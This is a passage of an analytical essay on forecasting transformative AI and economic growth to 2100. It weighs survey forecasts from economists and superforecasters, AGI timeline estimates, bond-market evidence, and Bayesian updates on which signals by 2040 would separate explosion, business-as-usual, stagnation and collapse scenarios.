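The record of failed predictions is good evidence of a common bias, but the calculation treats very different kinds of evidence as equal. Miller relied on his reading of the Bible and could not point to anything that was growing year by year. Someone who expects an AI explosion can point to measurements that might have come out differently. Also, no record could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down.

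### How far the suspicion reaches

Even if MacAskill is right that we are probably not living at the hinge of history, an explosion by 2100 could still be likely. The industrial revolution transformed the world, but an ordinary Briton in 1780 had little idea how to steer it and so had little influence in MacAskill's sense. People living through an AI explosion might be in a similar position. The explosion might also be one of many great changes, with the most influential people living long before or after it.

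The two claims do constrain each other. If an explosion would probably make this the most influential century, someone who thinks the explosion likely can't also think the hinge unlikely. In symbols, where X is the explosion and H is the claim about influence:

P(X) ≤ P(H) / P(H given X)

At the top of MacAskill's range, the credence in H is 1%. The credence in an explosion can then be at most 1% if an explosion would certainly make H true, and at most 10% if it would have a 10% chance of making H true. If that chance is 1% or less, there is no limit. The suspicion therefore counts heavily against the belief that superintelligence will arrive this century and settle the whole future, but much less against the belief that growth will reach 30% a year.

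Someone whose credences break the rule has to change one of them. Their credence in H is a poor choice to hold fixed, because the prior for H varies by many orders of magnitude depending on the method used to set it. Good evidence for an explosion might be a reason to raise their credence in H.

Another approach is to estimate the chance of a transformative change from how often one has happened. There have been two, farming and industry, in about 200,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another in the 74 years to 2100 is under 0.1%. Counting only the 10,000 years since farming began, which contain one such change, gives about 0.7%. Counting births instead of years gives about 17%, because both changes came within the first 100 billion births and, at today's rate, almost 10 billion more people will be born by 2100. Counting births seems the most sensible of the three methods if new ideas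 come from people. But two past cases are very few, and neither is evidence of whether the next change would involve AI.

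## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The survey took an average of eight hours to complete.

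Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios 39%, 47% and 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

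Yet the median economist expects the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, both in the late 2020s and in the late 2040s. That is higher than most official forecasts but close to the growth of recent years. The table shows the forecasts of annual growth from 2045 to 2049.

| Group | Median forecast | Median if AI progress is rapid | 80% range if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
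| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Even in the rapid case, every median forecast is far below the 30% annual growth that counts as explosive. The AI experts' 5.3% would double the economy in about 13 years, and the top of their range is less than a third of the threshold. The economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now, even though in this case machines would have surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. They mostly cite slow adoption and bottlenecks as reasons for their forecasts.

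Percentiles can miss a small chance of explosive growth, though. Someone who gave 30% growth a 9% chance could still put their 90th percentile at 7%. The survey also covers only the United States and stops in 2050. Karger and colleagues cite one direct estimate for the whole century, from Erdil and Besiroglu. They put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

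### Do economists disagree about AI or about growth?

Karger and colleagues attribute about 84% of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. They conclude that economists disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how fast AI will advance.

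The last share is so small because the economists expect fairly similar growth in all three scenarios. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 are 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, increasing its probability from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points.

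The conclusion is weaker for 2050 because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists could agree on what AI will do by 2030 but disagree about how much it will improve over the following twenty years, and the method would count that as a disagreement about economics.

People also predict more change when a question doesn't mention GDP. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that helped run the survey, also regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with agriculture as a "technology of the millennium", and an 11% chance that it will rank higher still. These add up to a 35% chance of transformative change, compared with about 32% for the superforecasters.

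These answers can be consistent with a median growth forecast of 2.5%, because a median doesn't depend on how extreme the top third of outcomes is. The panels also contain different people, and AI could change human life greatly without raising measured output much. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that the growth forecasts fully capture what experts believe.

### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The table includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. The Metaculus forecasts come from its list of AGI questions as of July 2026. The table also includes the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues, 2024) and forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group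 behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group published these in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it has happened |
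| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a simple Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and expert-level exams, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
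| AI Futures Project, 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code | Kokotajlo: median mid-2028 (April). Halstead: 60% by January 2030 (August) | Development goes as fast as is technically possible |

The panel's dates look early because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, they gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 0.8 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

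Small changes in wording can matter even more. In its survey, AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation. That should happen no later than machines being able to do every task, but the combined answer was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. The date for every task had itself been about 2059 a year earlier. The answers are therefore better evidence that researchers take the possibility of human-level AI this century seriously than evidence of when it will arrive.

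The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the automation of programming. Its simplest method is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((speed needed − 1) / (speed now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks AI now makes these programmers about twice as fast. In his median estimate, the extra speed doubles every five months and the milestone requires programmers to be 20 times as fast. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19 times their normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the milestone would arrive in spring 2028.

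This result depends heavily on two uncertain inputs. If AI makes programmers only 20% faster, the top of the range METR found in one study, and the extra speed doubles every ten months, the date becomes early 2032. METR thought its figures were too low, but employees' reports of their own speed are probably too high. The forecast also assumes that nobody slows development, though OpenAI did so twice in 2026.

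### Forecasts of catastrophe

Most forecasters think a catastrophe this century is less likely than Ord's total of 1 in 6 suggests. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters spent four months of 2022 forecasting such risks (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%.

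Superforecasters in the tournament also gave a 9% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Civilization could recover from many disasters of that size, so the chance of a collapse in Karnofsky's sense should lie between these figures and those for extinction.

AI researchers have given higher figures for AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a 2022 survey in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The question assumed that human-level AI would arrive, and many invited researchers didn't respond.

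### The argument from interest rates

Investors can lose money if their predictions are wrong, but survey respondents don't, so Chow and colleagues look for signs of transformative AI in the bond market. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, and no reason to save if they expect to be dead. Either expectation leads people to save less and try to borrow more, which should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

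Economists express the first part of this argument with the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption per person

γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% a year and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. A risk of extinction raises the rate as impatience does.

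In support of the argument, Chow and colleagues find that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also use inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates where governments don't sell inflation-linked bonds. But the records of inflation-linked bonds go back only to the 1980s or 1990s, so they contain few separate 20-year periods and none with anything close to explosive growth.

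Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post. They noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

Rates have since risen. The US government paid 2.973% above inflation on 30-year bonds in August 2026, the highest rate in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The rate was −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). TipsWatch attributes this year's rise mostly to inflation caused by the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by governments and companies.

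A rate of 3% is good evidence that investors are not confident of an explosion soon, but it can't rule out a credence of 10%. Suppose the Ramsey rule holds with the values above, and investors see some chance that growth will stay at 2% for 20 years and then jump to 30% for ten. The 30-year rate would be:

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
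| 100% | 11.6% |

A 10% chance of an explosion hardly moves the rate because investors will still need the bond's payout in the other 90% of cases. Even if an explosion made the bond worthless, that chance would add less than 0.4 percentage points to the rate. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond pays out would have about the same effect. Wars and government deficits can easily move rates by more than that.

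### Bond yields and AI news

If the argument is right, interest rates should rise when AI turns out better than expected, but they have tended to fall. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models from November 2022 to December 2025. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mostly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

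In a simple version of the theory, each release would have lowered expected annual growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to almost 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, so buyers of safe bonds expect to consume less even as the economy grows. The rich also save more of their income, which increases the demand for bonds. And faster growth could make government debt safer.

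Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, reach a similar result for the long-run real rate. They report that many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day periods around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Today's higher rates are therefore poor evidence that investors have started to expect explosive growth.

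There are other reasons to doubt that rates would reveal such an expectation. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford them. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI would also save more. And someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction still has to repay their debts in the other 90% of cases. An earlier Marginal Revolution post, *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), argues that AI will make some prices fall much faster than others, so people who buy different things will face different inflation rates and therefore different real rates.

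Business investment suggests much higher expectations. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion. Bond investors don't seem to share that optimism. Klein (2026) argues in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that real interest rates are too low even for a productivity boom like that of the 1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years.

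### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

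By contrast, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the speed of AI progress. The group estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. It chose the measures itself, but it is right that the scenario was more accurate than a forecast of little progress would have been.

These errors are a reason to expect AI to arrive earlier than the more cautious panels predict, but a much weaker reason to raise forecasts of growth. A forecaster who misjudged the olympiad can still be right about GDP, and people who predicted ordinary growth for the past few years were right.

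Much less is known about the accuracy of forecasts over decades. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually had answers within a year or so. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the growth survey, and colleagues have checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Both questions concern rare events in a slowly changing world, so the results provide little evidence about whether anyone can predict a break in a trend as large as the industrial revolution.

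### Who answers the surveys

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less widely cited than those invited, and only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results. But these adjustments don't correct for interest in AI, which probably affected who was willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

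Selection affects the other forecasts too. AI companies employ people who chose to work on AI, often because they expected it to matter. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and the AI Futures Project is a few people who share a view of where AI is heading. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders know their unreleased systems better than any panel does, but they also need to keep investors' confidence.

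The survey questions themselves can be misleading. Karger and colleagues asked which AI scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match for 2030, so respondents had to predict the panel's judgment as well as the technology. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error involving this kind of question. Respondents also had to divide all their probability among three scenarios. Even the least advanced, "slow", has robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected less progress than that would still have had to assign their probability to "slow" and would be counted as expecting at least that much.

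## Which observations would tell the views apart

The four views lead people to expect different things by about 2040, long before anyone can check a forecast for 2100. The table gives rough versions of those expectations. A few of the thresholds come from people who hold the views, and the others are approximate.

| By about 2040 | Explosion | Business as usual | Stagnation | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
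| Frontier growth | Above 5% for several years and still rising | Mostly 1.5% to 3% | Below 1% and falling | Normal until the catastrophe, then a deep and lasting fall |
| Total factor productivity | Grows well above 2% a year, unless growth comes mainly from building more machines | Grows about 1% a year | Hardly grows, despite heavy spending on research | Falls as supply chains break |
| Research done without people | AI can replace whole research teams at a similar cost | AI does many tasks, but people choose the problems and check the results | AI helps too little to make up for harder ideas and fewer researchers | Any amount, including all of it if AI causes the collapse |
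| Robot and electricity output | Robot production doubles every year or two, and electricity grows 10% a year or more | Robots spread steadily, and electricity grows by a few percent a year | Both level off | Both fall sharply |
| Population | Close to the UN's central projection | Close to the UN's central projection | Close to the UN's low scenario, or below it | Falls by a tenth or more within a few years |

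Population is the least useful row for telling the first three views apart, because everyone who will be an adult in 2040 has already been born. Productivity can also mislead. A fully automated economy that reinvested enough of its output could grow by 30% a year with no rise in total factor productivity.

An explosion in growth might also start too late for the table to capture. Coey cites an early version of Jones and Tonetti's results in which AI makes output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. That would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth before 2040, too little to distinguish from business as usual.

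### Thresholds that people have named

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets an unusually exact threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly caused much of it and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. The baseline is the fastest pace that lasted for at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic's models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

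Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally made training 9 times as effective each year, they would have to make it 81 times as effective in a year at the doubled rate. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April because readers could have taken the policy to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

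The AI Futures Project forecasts when programming will be automated. Kokotajlo expects this to happen when AI makes programmers 20 times as fast, while the figure in the group's full model is 32. His colleague Brendan Halstead gives the milestone an 80% chance by January 2035, provided nobody slows development. If it hasn't happened by then, people who share his forecast should become considerably less confident in a fast explosion.

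A reader commented under the forecast that however much AI speeds up human programmers, this doesn't show that it can work without them. The criticism is fair, and a company that dismissed its programmers and kept releasing good software would be better evidence.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should also reconsider if AI completes software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The think tank RAND published the work, which was drafted mostly by language models under human supervision. The second condition is hard to apply because "half of research" could mean half the hours, half the tasks or half the results.

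The most useful threshold may be "strong AGI", which both sides accept as a test. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, people from both camps define it as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, by about 2035. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

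The two camps met at a workshop in July 2025 to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. All expected early 2029 to look much like 2025. None would be very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues think developers will probably fix such failures within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Whether AI can reliably do ordinary errands in 2035 is therefore a better test of the two views than any result from 2028.

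### Early signs and late ones

If an explosion starts with AI research, the first signs will come from inside AI companies. Commenting on its April forecasts, the AI Futures Project said it would expect automation much sooner if time horizons were clearly growing faster than exponentially. It also planned to look for a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, as another way to estimate the date. Second Thoughts also considers AI's effect on its own development the most important part of *AI 2027*. The scenario's authors put this effect at only 17% of the level they had predicted, a shortfall hidden by their average over many measures, which showed progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

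Even faster-than-exponential progress needn't lead to a singularity, where a measure becomes infinite at a definite date, as output does on Roodman's curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that there would be no singularity if some measure of intelligence grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. The measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. The first doubling would take 3.7 months, the first 100 doublings about 37 months, and the first 10,000 about 31 years. Progress would keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, but it could still bring explosive growth, which requires only 30% a year.

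AI revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score because customers have to pay. In 2025 Erdil said he had learned more from OpenAI's revenue, which was roughly tripling each year, than from AI's progress in mathematics. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch's capabilities index, which takes about a year, though it expects growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Even at fivefold annual growth, a company with $100 billion in revenue would reach $10 trillion, about a third of US output, in under three years. So within a few years, either revenue growth must slow sharply or AI must become a very large part of the economy.

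*The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats AI investment and data centres' electricity demand as preconditions for a deeper change, not as proof of growth. This is sensible because a data centre uses just as much power if its owner has overestimated the demand for AI. Surges in both total electricity output and robot production would be stronger evidence, because they would mean that automation had reached factories and construction sites. They would also take longer to appear, since robots and power plants take longer to build.

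### Why GDP may lag behind

GDP would probably be among the last figures to change, because the automated part of the economy has to become fairly large before it affects the total, and official statistics can miss the early investment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve", an idea from the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Suppose a firm has a tenth of its staff spend a year redesigning its work around AI. It sells about a tenth less that year, and statisticians don't count the redesign as output. Measured productivity falls, then rises when the investment pays off.

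Lower spending could also hide the change in GDP figures. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues that rapid AI adoption has an ambiguous effect on measured GDP, because productivity rises but workers who lose income buy less. Even without these problems, annual figures take time to collect. If annual growth jumped to 30%, the economy would be 2.2 times as large by the end of the third year, before three years of data were available.

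How much warning GDP gives depends on the kind of explosion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which everyone would notice well before the fastest phase. But Sarma and colleagues note that AI capabilities could advance rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys them widely, and then GDP might give no warning.

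A collapse could be just as sudden. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, expects ordinary growth until "everybody falls over dead", as quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), so healthy growth figures could not refute his prediction. The collapse scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* are easier to test. In the two scenarios that Herrington found fit the data best, industrial output peaks by about the early 2030s. If it is still rising steadily in 2040, those scenarios were wrong.

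Stagnation would take longest to recognise in the growth figures. US growth typically varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year. If the years are independent, averaging over 16 of them reduces this variation to about half a point, barely enough to distinguish 1% growth from 2%. A fall that began in 2027 would become clear only in the early 2040s. The number of researchers should be an earlier sign. If it levels off and AI doesn't compensate, Bloom and colleagues' results imply that growth will fade.

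### An update with invented numbers

In 2025 Erdil suggested economic growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row as a sign of acceleration. His median date was then about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away. A stricter version for the richest economies would require three years in a row above 5% by 2035. The example below uses invented starting credences and probabilities to show how much seeing or not seeing such growth should change someone's views.

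| View | Credence now | Probability of three such years if the view is true | Credence if they happen | Credence if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Business as usual | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Stagnation | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| Collapse | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

To get the fourth column, we multiply the second by the third, which gives 0.08, 0.005, 0.00025 and 0.00025. These add up to 0.0855, the total probability of seeing three such years. Explosion accounts for 0.08 of that, or about 94%. For the last column, we repeat the calculation with the probability that the three years don't happen, which is 0.6 for explosion and almost 1 for the others. Explosion then accounts for 0.12 out of 0.9145, or about 13%.

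Seeing the growth raises the credence in an explosion by 74 percentage points, but not seeing it lowers the credence by only 7. This difference does not create a bias in favour of explosion, because the chance of seeing the growth is less than 9%, which keeps the average credence at 0.20.

The absence of evidence by a given date counts against a view only to the extent that the view made that evidence likely by then. Suppose someone gives the explosion view a credence of 0.20 and thinks that, if it is true, explosive growth has a 0.95 probability of arriving by 2035. If the growth doesn't arrive, they would have to cut their credence to about 0.01. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade. Ordinary growth in 2030 will count heavily against a confident forecast on his timetable, but hardly at all against a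 forecast of an explosion in the 2070s.

Repeated misses can greatly lower credence in the explosion view, even if each one lowers it only a little. If the view gave the same 0.4 chance in each of the next two decades, and the other probabilities also stayed the same, a third miss would bring the credence down to about 0.05 by 2055. It is a mistake never to lower one's credence on the grounds that the explosion could always come later.

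The rise to 0.94 depends heavily on the 0.01 for business as usual, which may be too low. The US economy grew by more than 5% in each of 1964, 1965 and 1966 without a growth explosion, though it hasn't done so for three years running since. If the probability were 0.05, the credence would rise only to 0.76. The strength of the evidence would therefore depend on whether the growth followed a deep recession and whether it was still speeding up in the third year.

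Several signs of the same change shouldn't count as independent evidence. If we already know that GDP is growing by 10% a year, a surge in electricity output adds little evidence, because such fast growth would almost always require it. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident in his forecast because extrapolating time horizons, programming speed and revenue gave similar dates. But he chose the main inputs for all three extrapolations himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

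### Observations that fit several views

High benchmark scores no longer separate the two camps, because both expected AI to beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028. They disagree about what the scores mean for real work. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce models that can handle new kinds of problems. That would be a better test of current methods, but someone would first have to design problems that the models could not have learned to solve from similar examples.

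Adoption figures are also ambiguous. Fast uptake fits the view that AI will spread more quickly than electricity did, but the lack of a visible effect on national output fits both slow diffusion and the early part of a J-curve. Wage data can also mislead. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* reports that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in occupations exposed to AI, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so AI probably did not cause most of that difference.

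*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes that AI is developing normally as long as simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. This test doesn't work well, because a smooth trend can lead to an explosion. The AI Futures Project, for example, gets its early dates by extending such trends. The paper's better tests are whether AI improves its own training without human oversight, and whether computing power, energy and data still limit it.

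A fall in AI companies' share prices would fit every view. It could mean that AI is less useful than investors hoped, but also that companies had built data centres too early, competition had cut profits, or a war had begun. The Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the internet went on to transform commerce. Suppose the probability of such a fall by 2035 is 0.5 if an explosion is coming this century and 0.6 if business as usual will continue (these numbers are also invented). The Bayes factor is then only 1.2 in favour of business as usual. A crash could still delay an explosion by making new data centres harder to fund.
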